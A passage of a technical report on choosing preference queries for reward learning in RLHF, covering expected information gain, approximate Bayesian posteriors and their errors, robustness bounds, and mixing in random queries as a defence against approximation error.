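# Protecting active preference queries against errors in the approximate posterior

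## Choosing preference questions with an approximate posterior

Active preference learning methods find out what a person wants by asking a small number of questions. A computer shows the person two options, such as two chatbot replies or two clips of a robot moving, and the person picks one. The computer uses these choices to estimate a reward function, which gives every option a number that is higher for options the person likes better. Engineers then train the chatbot or robot to score well on this function, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

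People have limited time to compare options, and Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, note that each choice carries at most one bit of information, while a reward model can need thousands of choices. The comparisons should therefore be selected carefully. The standard method tracks the remaining uncertainty about the reward and asks the question whose answer would reduce it most. For a large reward model, nobody can compute that uncertainty exactly, so the system uses an approximation, and a bad approximation leads it to ask less informative questions.

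### Comparisons, answers and the reward posterior

A preference query is a pair of options, $q = (a, b)$, that the system shows to a person. The answer $y$ is 1 if the person picks $a$ and 0 if the person picks $b$. The usual account of how people answer is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(a \succ b \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,[r_\theta(a) - r_\theta(b)]\right)}$$

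Here $r_\theta$ is the reward function, $\theta$ are its parameters, and $\beta$ sets how consistently the person picks the better option. With $\beta = 1$, two options with equal reward are equally likely to be chosen. If their rewards differ by 1, the person has a 73% chance of choosing the better one, and if they differ by 2.2, the chance is 90%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences in reward affect the answers. Adding 10 to the reward of every option would leave these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot reveal such a shift.

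Before the first question the system has a prior $p(\theta)$, a spread of probability over reward functions. Bayes' rule then combines it with the answers collected so far, $D$:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(\theta)\prod_i p(y_i \mid q_i, \theta)}{\int p(\theta')\prod_i p(y_i \mid q_i, \theta')\,d\theta'}$$

This is the reward posterior. Reward functions that made the observed picks likely gain probability, and the others lose it.

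### What a question is worth

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats. The expected information gain (EIG) of a query is the entropy of the reward posterior now, minus the entropy it will have on average once the answer is in:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H[\theta \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\,H[\theta \mid y, q, D]$$

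In this form it is painful to compute. A pool of 1,000 candidate comparisons with two possible answers each calls for 2,000 hypothetical posteriors, and for the entropy of every one of them in a space with as many dimensions as the reward model has parameters. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, got around this with a symmetry. The EIG is the mutual information between the reward parameters and the answer. Leaving out the $q$ and $D$ that stand behind every term, and writing $H[\theta \mid y]$ for the average over answers,

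$$H[\theta] - H[\theta \mid y] = H[\theta] + H[y] - H[\theta, y] = H[y] - H[y \mid \theta]$$

What the answer would reveal about the reward equals what the reward would reveal about the answer. Hence

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H[y \mid q, D] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid D)}\,H[y \mid q, \theta]$$

Houlsby and colleagues named this form BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. It requires computing only the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, and the same posterior is used for all 1,000 candidates. In practice, the system samples reward functions from the posterior and averages over them.

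The term $H[y \mid q, D]$ is the total predictive entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer is given everything known so far. The subtracted term is the average entropy given the parameters. It measures the noise in the person's answers, which would remain even if the true reward function were known.

Suppose only two reward functions are left, equally probable, and they disagree about a comparison: one gives option $a$ a 90% chance of winning and the other gives it 10%. The averaged prediction is 50%, so the total entropy is 0.693 nats. Under either reward function alone, the answer is fairly predictable, with an entropy of 0.325 nats. The EIG is the difference, 0.368 nats, which is over half of the most that a yes-or-no answer can carry. If both reward functions instead predict 50%, the total entropy is still 0.693 nats, but so is the average entropy given the parameters, and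 the EIG is zero. The person likes the two options equally whichever reward function is right, so the answer doesn't help determine which one is. A rule that picked the comparison with the highest total entropy would rate the two comparisons the same.

Maximizing EIG selects only the next question. Houlsby and colleagues note that finding the best set of questions is NP-hard in general, though greedy selection often comes close. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) showed that when many questions are asked at once, the highest-scoring ones can be near copies of one another.

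### Why the posterior is out of reach, and what stands in for it

The exact posterior is hard to compute because the denominator of Bayes' rule is an integral over every possible setting of the parameters. Even for a linear reward, a Gaussian prior and Bradley-Terry answers give a posterior with no simple formula, though numerical methods can handle it when there are only a few weights. A neural reward model has thousands to billions of parameters. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) describes the posteriors of modern networks as having millions of dimensions and many separate peaks. Even writing down a Gaussian approximation is impractical at that scale, because the covariance matrix for a million parameters has a trillion entries.

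The Laplace approximation first trains the model to find the most probable parameters, $\theta_{\mathrm{MAP}}$. It then computes the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at that point, $H$ (the Hessian), and uses a Gaussian centred on $\theta_{\mathrm{MAP}}$ with covariance $H^{-1}$ as its posterior. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, apply it to a language-model reward. The full Hessian is too big to store, so they compute it only for the final layer, which has about 512 parameters. This leaves out any uncertainty about the earlier layers. The Gaussian is also symmetric, so when the exact posterior is skewed, it gives some parameter values too much probability and others too little. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that for logistic regression, which is what Bradley-Terry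 becomes when the reward is linear, the approximation is rough with few data points and improves as they accumulate. Active querying is therefore most useful when the approximation is roughest, because both happen while there are few answers.

Variational inference approximates the posterior $p$ by searching a family of simple distributions for the member $q$ that minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$. The family is most often the "mean-field" Gaussians, which treat every parameter as independent of the rest. The divergence is the average of $\log(q/p)$ under $q$, so it becomes huge if $q$ puts probability where $p$ has almost none but hardly rises if $q$ leaves out regions that $p$ covers. As a result, the chosen $q$ is usually too narrow, or underdispersed. For a Gaussian posterior with covariance $\Sigma$, the best mean-field variance for parameter $k$ is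 $1/(\Sigma^{-1})_{kk}$. *Beyond prediction* (2015) shows that this never exceeds the true variance $\Sigma_{kk}$ and equals it only if the parameter is uncorrelated with all the others. Expectation propagation, another optimisation method, aims to minimise the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, describe such approximations as covering the whole posterior, which makes them more likely to be too wide, or overdispersed.

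Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, proved for linear regression that the mean-field posterior is too wide along the main direction of the data, though too narrow in others. This can affect how questions are ranked, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose a chatbot's reward has one weight for length and one for formality, and past comparisons mostly traded length against formality. The answers have narrowed down the difference between the weights but left their sum uncertain. Let each weight have a variance of 1 under the exact posterior, with a correlation of 0.9 between them.

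| Comparison | Exact variance of the reward difference | Mean-field variance | Exact EIG (nats) | Mean-field EIG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply is longer and more formal | 3.8 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| One reply is longer, the other more formal | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The EIG columns use the closed-form approximation of Houlsby and colleagues, with an average predicted difference of zero and a probit response curve, which is close to the logistic curve. The "longer and more formal" comparison has six times the EIG of the other under the exact posterior, but the two tie under the mean-field posterior, so the system has no basis for choosing the good question over one that would add little information.

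An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately, often from different random starting points, with each model treated as one draw from the posterior. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) uses an ensemble of small add-on networks on top of one frozen model, because training a language model several times takes a lot of compute. Izmailov and colleagues object that ensembles represent only the peaks of the posterior, but they found that ensemble predictions came closer to a near-exact reference than those of standard variational inference did. Ensembles can also be too small. Zhou and Biyik trained five members, a common number, while their other methods drew 100 samples. Five linear reward models can differ along at most four independent directions. If a comparison is at right angles to all four, the five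 models make the same prediction and the estimated EIG is exactly zero, even if nobody has ever asked about that comparison.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) moves through parameter space by a random rule, built so that in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Researchers treat Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to take long steps, as the gold standard for neural networks. It has no systematic error if run for long enough, but Izmailov and colleagues needed 512 specialised processors and report that a single draw can take tens of thousands of passes over the training data. Faster variants are biased because they estimate the gradient from small batches and skip the accept-or-reject correction. Stopping a chain early can make the approximate posterior too narrow, since the chain may have covered only part of the true one, while batch noise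 can make it wider. MCMC is still slow when confined to the last layer. In Zhou and Biyik's comparison, it took over a thousand steps after every answer and ran more than 40 times slower than their own method, which tracks a Gaussian in a 200-dimensional slice of parameter space.

### Approximation error and misspecification

All of these faults are approximation error, the gap between the exact posterior under the assumed model and the posterior that the system computes. This error is usually hard to see because there is no exact posterior to compare with the approximation, but preference learning is a rare exception. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020), in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, proved that with a Gaussian-process prior (a flexible prior over functions) and probit answers, the exact posterior is a skewed generalisation of the Gaussian, and they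 found an efficient way to sample from it. When they ran the same search for a person's preferred option with the exact posterior and with Laplace's approximation, the search with the exact posterior consistently converged faster. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) repeats the comparison on 45 random preferences among 25 points, with the same prior and answers for every method, and finds that Laplace and expectation propagation both fail to capture the posterior's skew.

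Misspecification is a fault in the assumed model, so computing the posterior exactly does not remove it. The Bradley-Terry model above assumes that a single reward function lies behind all the answers, but Liu and colleagues observe that preference data typically come from many annotators who differ in expertise, attention and values. Suppose half of them pick $a$ over $b$ 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The pooled answers split evenly, so the exact posterior concentrates around a reward difference of zero, which implies indifference even though every annotator has a strong preference. Collecting more answers narrows the posterior around zero without correcting the error.

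Zhou and Biyik had a similar problem when they replaced simulated answers with answers from a crowd. None of their five methods predicted held-out answers well, which they attributed to the mixture of preferences. More computing power would not have helped much, because a better approximation would only be closer to the posterior of the same wrong model. The error also affects EIG, which averages over the answers that the assumed model predicts.

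### Why a posterior that is too narrow stays too narrow

Active querying uses the posterior to choose which data to collect, so a poor posterior can do more harm than in ordinary supervised learning, where the harm is limited because the training data don't depend on the posterior.

In the earlier example with two equally probable reward functions, the comparison was worth 0.368 nats. If the approximation wrongly puts 99% of the probability on one of them, the averaged prediction moves from 50% to 89%, and the estimated EIG falls to 0.017 nats, about a twentieth of the true value. The system would then ask any comparison with an estimate of 0.02 nats first. While the more informative comparison goes unasked, the likelihood gains no factor that could distinguish the two reward functions. The approximation can make the same mistake in the next round, and the system's own estimates would not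 reveal the error. An overdispersed posterior also wastes questions, but the system still receives answers to them.

Much of the theory on this loop comes from bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions ("arms") and receives a noisy reward. A popular strategy is Thompson sampling: draw one reward function from the posterior, take the action that is best under it, update, and repeat. The usual yardstick is regret, the reward lost over $T$ rounds compared with always taking the best action:

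$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = T\,m^* - \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_{A_t}$$

where $m^*$ is the mean reward of the best arm and $m_{A_t}$ that of the arm taken in round $t$. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the learner never stops losing. If it grows more slowly, the average loss per round shrinks to nothing.

Phan and colleagues simulated the loop with two arms whose true mean rewards were 0.6 and 0.5, and a prior that put them at 0.1 and 0.9, wrongly favouring the second arm. They ran 100 rounds of Thompson sampling 1,000 times each with the exact posterior, with its standard deviations multiplied by 0.3, and with them multiplied by 4.5. Both distortions raised regret. With the wider posterior, the sampler chose the worse arm too often, but its data still showed which arm was better. With the narrower posterior, it chose the worse arm most of the time. Even the exact posterior given those 100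 rounds of data left it uncertain which arm was better, so better inference at the end could not correct the problem.

They also proved that, however small the permitted error in $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ or certain other divergences, there is a prior and an approximation within that limit for which the algorithm chooses the worse arm in every round, so regret is linear. The construction requires that the worse arm's rewards carry no information about which arm is better. This is a worst case. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) stress in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* that a mismatched posterior sometimes leaves decisions unharmed and sometimes degrades them badly through the feedback.

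### Low regret is a different aim from learning the reward

A bandit learner loses reward whenever it takes a bad action. A system that asks preference questions can show someone two poor options with about the same penalty as two good ones, and it may learn more from the poor ones. Riquelme and colleagues point out that Thompson sampling never selects an action that has no chance of being the best, even if its outcome would be informative about the others. A system that maximises EIG would select such an action if it were the most informative.

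A learner can also achieve low regret while learning almost nothing about the options it has dismissed. This is acceptable for a bandit, but less so for a reward function that engineers will later use as a training target. Liu and colleagues warn that such training can push a model towards outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data. Some systems aim both to choose good options and to learn about uncertain ones. Cercola and colleagues pick one option by Thompson sampling and choose its rival by a blend of two scores, one favouring strong candidates and one favouring uncertain comparisons. An even blend needed the fewest queries to find the optimum of a small test function. The bandit results are therefore good evidence that the feedback loop exists and of how it works, but their growth rates for regret are much weaker evidence of how many labels a reward model needs.

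### What a defence costs and what it buys

A system can break the loop by asking some questions at random, requiring its questions to differ from one another, deliberately widening the posterior, or adding a bonus for options about which it has little data. Each of these defences overrides the EIG ranking to some degree. This loses information if the posterior was accurate, but can recover information that the ranking would have missed if the posterior was wrong. Melo and colleagues partly blame biased approximate inference for earlier attempts at active querying that did no better than random choice. A defence is worth using if the information it recovers outweighs the information it loses, given how often the posterior is wrong, but whoever runs the system seldom knows when that is the case.

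## Measuring what a defence costs and what it protects

Comparing defences takes two numbers, one for an accurate posterior and one for a wrong one. Let $G_T(\pi, \hat p)$ be the information, in nats, that a query policy $\pi$ gathers from $T$ answers when it chooses its queries from the posterior $\hat p$. The exact posterior $p$ always does the measuring, whatever the policy believed when it chose. Write $g$ for the undefended policy, which asks whatever has the highest estimated EIG, and $\pi$ for the same policy with a defence added. Then

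$$\text{efficiency cost} = G_T(g, p) - G_T(\pi, p)$$

$$\text{protection} = G_T(\pi, \hat p) - G_T(g, \hat p)$$

If the posterior is wrong in a fraction $w$ of cases, the defence has a net benefit when $w$ exceeds cost / (cost + protection). Cost and protection can also be measured in labels, as the number of extra answers one policy needs to reach the same information as the other.

Protection can be negative, because a defence can make a bad choice worse. The efficiency cost of a single query cannot be negative, because $g$ picks the best query. Over several queries it can be, because greedy choice does not always find the best sequence. Neither quantity measures the effect of misspecification, because both are defined relative to the exact posterior under the assumed model.

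### An example with two reward directions

Suppose the reward has two independent unknown parts: A, how much the person values short replies, and B, how much they value formal ones. The exact posterior gives A a variance of 1 and B a variance of 4. To keep the arithmetic exact, let the person answer with a number instead of a choice, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. A question about a direction with variance $v$ then has

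$$\mathrm{EIG} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + v), \qquad v_{\text{new}} = \frac{v}{1+v}$$

The new variance doesn't depend on the person's answer, so the information gained from each question equals its EIG exactly, which is 0.347 nats for A and 0.805 for B. The exact greedy policy selects B, then A, then B again, and gains a total of 1.445 nats from the three answers.

If the approximation gives B a variance of 0.25, B's score falls to 0.112 nats. A scores 0.347 nats on the first query, 0.203 on the second and 0.144 on the third, so the policy queries A three times before the two directions tie. By then it has gained 0.693 nats, less than half the exact policy's gain.

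A crude defence is to ignore the posterior and alternate between A and B, starting with A. The order A, B, A yields 1.354 nats whether or not the posterior is right. Compared with relying on the posterior, alternating loses 0.091 nats when the posterior is right and gains 0.661 nats when it is this wrong, so alternating is better on average if the posterior is this wrong more than about 12% of the time.

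### How much information a wrong score can lose

Suppose that the estimated EIG of every query, $\hat E(q)$, is within $d$ of the true value $E(q)$. Let $q^*$ be the query with the highest true EIG and $\hat q$ the one with the highest estimate. Then

$$E(\hat q) \;\ge\; \hat E(\hat q) - d \;\ge\; \hat E(q^*) - d \;\ge\; E(q^*) - 2d$$

The outer steps use the error limit, and the middle step holds because $\hat q$ has the highest estimate. The chosen query's true EIG is therefore at most $2d$ below the best query's. No smaller bound holds without further assumptions. If the best query has a true EIG of 0.5 nats and another has $0.5 - 2d$, the errors can bring both estimates to $0.5 - d$, and the system may break the tie in favour of the worse query.

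The guarantee is weak when the error is large. In the two-direction example, B's score is off by 0.693 nats, so the bound permits a loss of 1.386, more than either question is worth. The actual loss on the first question is 0.458. For yes-or-no answers, whose EIG never exceeds 0.693 nats, the bound rules out no possible loss once $d$ reaches 0.347.

The same argument gives a tighter bound: the loss is at most the amount by which the system overestimates the query it chose, plus the amount by which it underestimates the best one. In the earlier table of comparisons about length and formality, those amounts were 0.04 and 0.27 nats. The system loses exactly their sum, 0.31 nats, if it breaks the tie badly. An error that adds the same amount to every score causes no loss.

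The losses add up over many queries. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) showed that greedy selection of $L$ observations gathers at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the most information that any $L$ observations could give. This holds when the observations are independent given the unknowns, as Bradley-Terry answers are. If every estimated gain is off by up to $\varepsilon$, the guarantee falls by $2L\varepsilon$, which is the $2d$ bound added up over the $L$ queries.

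That result covers questions the system picks in advance. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) extends it to policies that react to answers, but only if the expected gain of a question never rises as answers come in. EIG can violate this condition. In the earlier example with two candidate reward functions, a surprising answer that moves the odds from 99:1 back to even raises the comparison's EIG more than twentyfold.

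A fixed error also becomes more harmful as learning proceeds, because the information gained per query shrinks. The $n$-th question about a single direction yields roughly $1/(2n)$ nats. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the permitted loss per query is 0.04 nats, which exceeds the gain from another question in that direction after about a dozen answers.

The effect of a relative error depends on what it applies to. If every chosen question has at least $1/\alpha$ of the best available gain, *Adaptive Submodularity* proves that the policy achieves at least a fraction $1 - e^{-1/\alpha}$ of the optimum. In the two-direction example, $\alpha$ reaches 5.6 by the third question, which guarantees 16% of the optimum, and the policy achieved 48%.

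Errors in the estimated total information of a whole set of questions are much more dangerous than errors in the scores of single questions. *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions* (Horel and Singer, 2024) proves that greedy choice of $k$ items keeps a constant-factor guarantee if the relative error shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, and can lose it if the error shrinks more slowly. *Submodular Optimization under Noise* (2016) sketches a case in which any constant relative error limits greedy choice to a fraction of the optimum of order $1/k$. With 100 questions, a 1% error in the total is as large as the average contribution of one question, so it can hide which question to add next. A system that scores whole batches is therefore more exposed to such errors than one that scores single questions from a fresh posterior.

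### Stability theorems for expected utility

The $2d$ bound takes $d$ as given. Duong, Helin and Rojo-Garcia (2022), in *Stability Estimates for the Expected Utility in Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, worked out how large it can be when someone replaces the likelihood, the model of how answers arise, with a cheaper surrogate. Their expected utility is the EIG, and their designs are what this report calls queries. They measure the surrogate's error by its average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the exact likelihood:

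$$\kappa_N(q) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_N(y \mid \theta, q)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid \theta, q)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the effort put into the surrogate, for instance the number of interpolation points. The theorems rest on three assumptions:

- $\kappa_N(q)$ is at most a constant times some $\psi(N)$ that shrinks to zero, with the same constant and rate for every query.
- Queries that are close together have likelihoods that are close together.
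- The squared log-ratio between the likelihood of an answer and its overall probability has an average below some fixed limit.

Under the first and third assumptions, the largest error in EIG over all queries shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\psi(N)}$. Under all three, if the queries that look best under successive surrogates converge, their limit is a truly optimal query. Duong and colleagues show that the square-root rate is the best possible in general, using a linear measurement $y = ax + \text{noise}$ and a surrogate slope $a_N$. In this example the divergence is $\tfrac12 (a_N - a)^2$, while the error in EIG is proportional to $|a_N - a|$.

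An approximate reward posterior usually has an error that never shrinks. A mean-field family stays mean-field however long the optimiser runs, and the convergence theorems do not apply to it. What survives is the inequality behind them, which holds for any fixed surrogate:

$$|E(q) - \hat E(q)| \le \sqrt{K\kappa} + 2\kappa$$

where $K$ is the average squared log-ratio from the third assumption, taken under the exact and surrogate likelihoods and summed. For the earlier comparison on which two reward functions predicted 90% and 10%, $K$ is about 1.14. A seemingly small divergence of 0.01 nats then allows an error of 0.127 nats in the score. If that held for every query, the $2d$ bound would permit a loss of 0.25 nats, out of the 0.368 that the comparison is worth. There is one consolation for a finite pool of comparisons: if the best one leads the rest by more than $2d$, a fixed error never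 changes the choice.

The theorems also don't cover errors in the prior, which is the more serious gap for active querying. When the system scores its next question, it uses the current posterior as the prior, and that posterior contains the approximation error. Helin, Marzouk and Rojo-Garcia (2025), in *Bayesian optimal experimental design with Wasserstein information criteria*, knew of no comparable result for EIG under a changed prior. They proved one for a different score, the average Wasserstein distance between prior and posterior, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. Their proof assumes Gaussian noise and a prior with thin tails. Wu, Liang and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Expected Information Gain*, extended the approach to a wider family of distances. They object to the Kullback-Leibler divergence because it becomes very large where an approximation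 wrongly puts almost no probability, and because it is undefined between a continuous prior and a finite set of samples.

These objections have less force for yes-or-no preference questions. A system can compute BALD from as few as five sampled reward functions, and the score cannot blow up. A bound for a wrong prior is also easy to derive in this case. Let $\tau$ be the share of probability that the approximation puts in the wrong place, and let $h$ be the entropy of a yes-or-no answer. The average prediction moves by at most $\tau$, which moves its entropy by at most $h(\tau)$ as long as $\tau$ is below one half. The average entropy given the parameters moves by at most $\tau \ln 2$. Hence

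$$d \le h(\tau) + \tau \ln 2$$

If 1% of the probability is misplaced ($\tau = 0.01$), no score is off by more than 0.063 nats, but $\tau$ is rarely that small. The bound is also uninformative for samples, because a finite set of samples has $\tau = 1$ against a continuous posterior even when it gives good predictions.

### Near-optimal querying from a wrong prior

Cuong, Ye and Lee (2016), in *Robustness of Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning Against Prior Misspecification*, analysed a whole run of questions. In their setting, a hypothesis is a complete labelling of a pool of examples, the true labelling is drawn from a prior $p_0$, and the algorithm uses a different prior $p_1$. They measure the difference between the priors by the $\ell_1$ distance, $\|p_1 - p_0\| = \sum_h |p_1[h] - p_0[h]|$, which ranges from 0 to 2 and equals $2\tau$.

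Their central condition is that the utility, the value of having asked a set of questions, is Lipschitz in the prior: changing the prior by some distance changes the utility by at most $L$ times that distance. Let $M$ be the largest value the utility can take, and let the algorithm $A$ always achieve at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best expected utility under the prior it receives. Then

$$f_{p_0}(A(p_1)) \ge \alpha \max_\pi f_{p_0}(\pi) - (\alpha + 1)(L + M)\,\|p_1 - p_0\|$$

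The proof applies the $2d$ argument to policies instead of single queries. Switching priors changes any policy's expected utility by at most $(L+M)\|p_1 - p_0\|$, because the utility and its average both depend on the prior. The penalty for comparing policies under the wrong prior is therefore this amount counted twice, once scaled by $\alpha$. Unlike Krause and Guestrin's bound, this penalty doesn't grow with the number of questions.

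The theorem covers maximum Gibbs error, an algorithm that asks the question on which two random guesses at the answer are most likely to disagree. Its utility is the share of prior probability that the answers rule out, with $L = M = 1$ and $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$. The theorem guarantees 63% of the optimal utility minus 3.26 times the distance. Because the utility cannot exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing once the distance passes 0.19, which corresponds to misplacing less than a tenth of the probability.

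Cuong and colleagues also show that the Lipschitz condition matters. Take four hypotheses and two possible questions:

| Hypothesis | Answer to question 1 | Answer to question 2 | True prior | Perturbed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | $1/2 - \delta$ |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | $1/2 - \delta$ |
| $h_3$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | $\delta$ |
| $h_4$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | $\delta$ |

Let the utility be the number of nonzero-probability hypotheses that the answer eliminates. Under the perturbed prior, each question eliminates two, so an algorithm optimal for that prior may ask question 2. Under the true prior, question 2 eliminates nothing, while question 1 identifies the true hypothesis. This happens however small $\delta$ is, because the utility counts a hypothesis with a one-in-a-million chance the same as one with an even chance.

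Using EIG would avoid this particular mistake. With $\delta = 0.01$, question 1 scores 0.693 nats and question 2 scores 0.098. But EIG is not Lipschitz in general either. Without noise in the answers, its utility is minus the logarithm of the probability of the answers received. This has no upper limit, but a Lipschitz utility has to be bounded, so the theorem doesn't cover it. If there is enough noise that every answer always has a predicted probability of at least 10%, the score of a single question is Lipschitz with a moderate constant.

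When the right prior is unknown, they propose using a mixture of several priors, which start with equal weight and are reweighted by how well each predicted the answers. They tested this with logistic regression on seven text-classification tasks from the 20 Newsgroups collection and seven smaller datasets. The four candidate priors were Gaussians of different widths. Each run began with 10 random labels and then selected 150 examples. The scores below are areas under the accuracy curve, averaged over tasks and 100 runs.

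| Prior | 20 Newsgroups | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single prior (the widest) | 83.37 | 77.05 |
| Worst single prior (the narrowest) | 73.48 | 72.72 |
| Mixture | 82.71 | 76.59 |
| Mixture, random labels | 78.86 | 74.06 |

The mixture scored about half a point below the best prior, and 9.2 and 3.9 points above the worst. Active selection with the narrowest prior did worse than random selection with the mixture. These figures resemble a loss of efficiency and a gain in protection, but they overstate how much comes from better questions, because the prior also shapes the classifier that the researchers tested. Their theory for mixtures is less encouraging, because when the true prior is one of four components and its rarest hypothesis has a probability of 1%, the bound allows the expected number of questions to be 301 times the optimum, even for an exact algorithm.

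### Is a wrong prior a fair model of approximation error?

When the system is choosing only the next question, a bad approximation makes EIG wrong in the same way as a bad prior, because EIG depends only on the distribution the system holds now. Similarly, *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (Go and Isaac, 2022) finds that sampling distorts EIG much as a changed prior does. Its example is a doctor choosing between two blood tests. One almost never misses the condition but gives a false positive for half of healthy patients, and the other is wrong 18.4% of the time whether or not the patient has the condition. If the patient has a 50% chance of having the condition, both tests have an EIG of 0.22 nats. The first test has the higher EIG at 60%, and the second does at 40%.

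Go and Isaac score each experiment by roughly its lowest expected information gain (EIG) over all priors within a fixed Kullback-Leibler distance of the one in use. This guards against moderate errors, but every prior within that distance gives zero probability to anything the original gives zero. So if all the members of an ensemble agree about direction B, none of these priors gives any probability to their being wrong about it.

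The error can also be too large for the guarantee to cover. In the two-direction example, one wrong variance puts the approximation at an $\ell_1$ distance of 1.16 from the exact posterior, about six times the distance at which the guarantee for maximum Gibbs error runs out. *Adaptive Submodularity* instead requires the wrong prior to stay between fixed multiples of the true one everywhere. Two Gaussians of different widths always violate this condition, because the ratio of their densities goes to zero or infinity in the tails.

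The model fits worst on the timing of errors. Cuong and colleagues perturb the prior once and then update it exactly, whereas a system with an approximate posterior refits it after every answer and can make the same error each time.

In the two-direction example, suppose first that the system starts with the wrong variance for B but updates exactly. Precision, which is one divided by the variance, rises by 1 with every answer about a direction. The system starts with a precision of 4 for B when the correct value is 0.25, which is equivalent to adding 3.75 answers about B that nobody gave. After three questions about A, the two directions are tied, and the system asks about B within the next two questions. From then on it alternates between them, and the imaginary answers matter less as real ones accumulate.

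If the approximation collapses B's variance to zero at every refit, B's score is always zero and A's never is, so the system asks about A forever. If each refit instead returns a variance of 0.001 for B, the system asks about A 999 times before the two scores tie.

| Answers | Exact greedy (nats) | Wrong start, exact updates (nats) | B collapsed at every refit (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.445 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
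| 5 | 1.832 | 1.609 | 0.896 |
| 11 | 2.505 | 2.456 | 1.242 |
| 21 | 3.102 | 3.088 | 1.546 |

With exact updates, the shortfall drops from 0.752 nats to 0.014. With the recurring error, it keeps growing, roughly as half the logarithm of the number of answers. Results on wrong priors therefore concern errors that active querying tends to correct without a defence, and the main reason to add one is to protect against recurring errors.

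### Why results in different units do not convert

Papers on these defences report results in nats, labels saved, accuracy, effective sample size and regret. There is no fixed way to convert between these measures, even in an example as small as this one.

After three answers, both faulty policies in the table are 0.752 nats behind. The one that updates exactly makes up the difference with one or two more answers. The one that never asks about B needs 14 more, or 17 in total, to reach the 1.445 nats that the exact policy had after three. The number of extra answers needed to make up the same deficit depends on which questions the policy asks next.

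Two policies that gain the same amount of information can also leave different total variance. Those 17 answers leave B's variance at 4, where it started, so the two variances sum to 4.06, compared with 0.94 under the exact policy. Helin and colleagues point out that EIG can favour an experiment that determines one quantity almost perfectly and leaves the others uncertain, whereas a criterion based on squared error spreads the effort more evenly. An engineer who plans to train a model on the whole reward function would usually care more about the sum of the variances.

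Accuracy depends on the test questions. If the test pairs differ only in length, the policy that asked about A three times will look better than the exact policy, because its variance for A is half as large. The number of labels saved also depends on the test questions, because it is calculated from how many answers are needed to reach a chosen accuracy. It also changes with the accuracy chosen.

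The utility in the maximum Gibbs error result also saturates, which makes it a poor substitute for nats. Ruling out 99.9% of the prior probability instead of 99% adds 0.009 to the utility but 2.3 nats of information. Even when the best policy rules out nearly all the prior probability, a guarantee of 63% of its utility ensures only about one nat, however many questions the system has asked.

Effective sample size is the number of independent random draws that would estimate a given average as precisely as the existing data do. It depends on the average chosen, so it can be large for A even when there are no data on B. A policy can also have zero regret and never learn B, if the best reply is the same for every plausible value of B.

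## Mixing in random queries

The simplest defence is to choose some queries without using the posterior. With probability $e$, the system picks a comparison uniformly at random from the pool, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest estimated EIG. Bandit researchers call such rules epsilon-greedy, or forced exploration. *Exponentiated Gradient Exploration for Active Learning* (2014) proposed adding such a rule to any existing active learner and tuning $e$ from the data. Simpler versions fix $e$ in advance or lower it on a set schedule.

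### The cost and the floor for one question

Let $E^*$ be the highest true EIG in the pool, $\bar E$ the average over the pool, and $E(\hat q)$ the true EIG of the question that the system's own scores rank first. A random question is worth $\bar E$ on average. If the posterior is accurate, $E(\hat q) = E^*$, and

$$\text{efficiency cost} = E^* - \left[(1-e)E^* + e\bar E\right] = e\,(E^* - \bar E)$$

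If the posterior is wrong, the mixed policy still gathers

$$(1-e)\,E(\hat q) + e\,\bar E \;\ge\; e\,\bar E$$

because EIG is never negative. This floor holds however bad the approximation is. The protection is $e\,(\bar E - E(\hat q))$, which is negative if the faulty scores still pick a better question than chance would.

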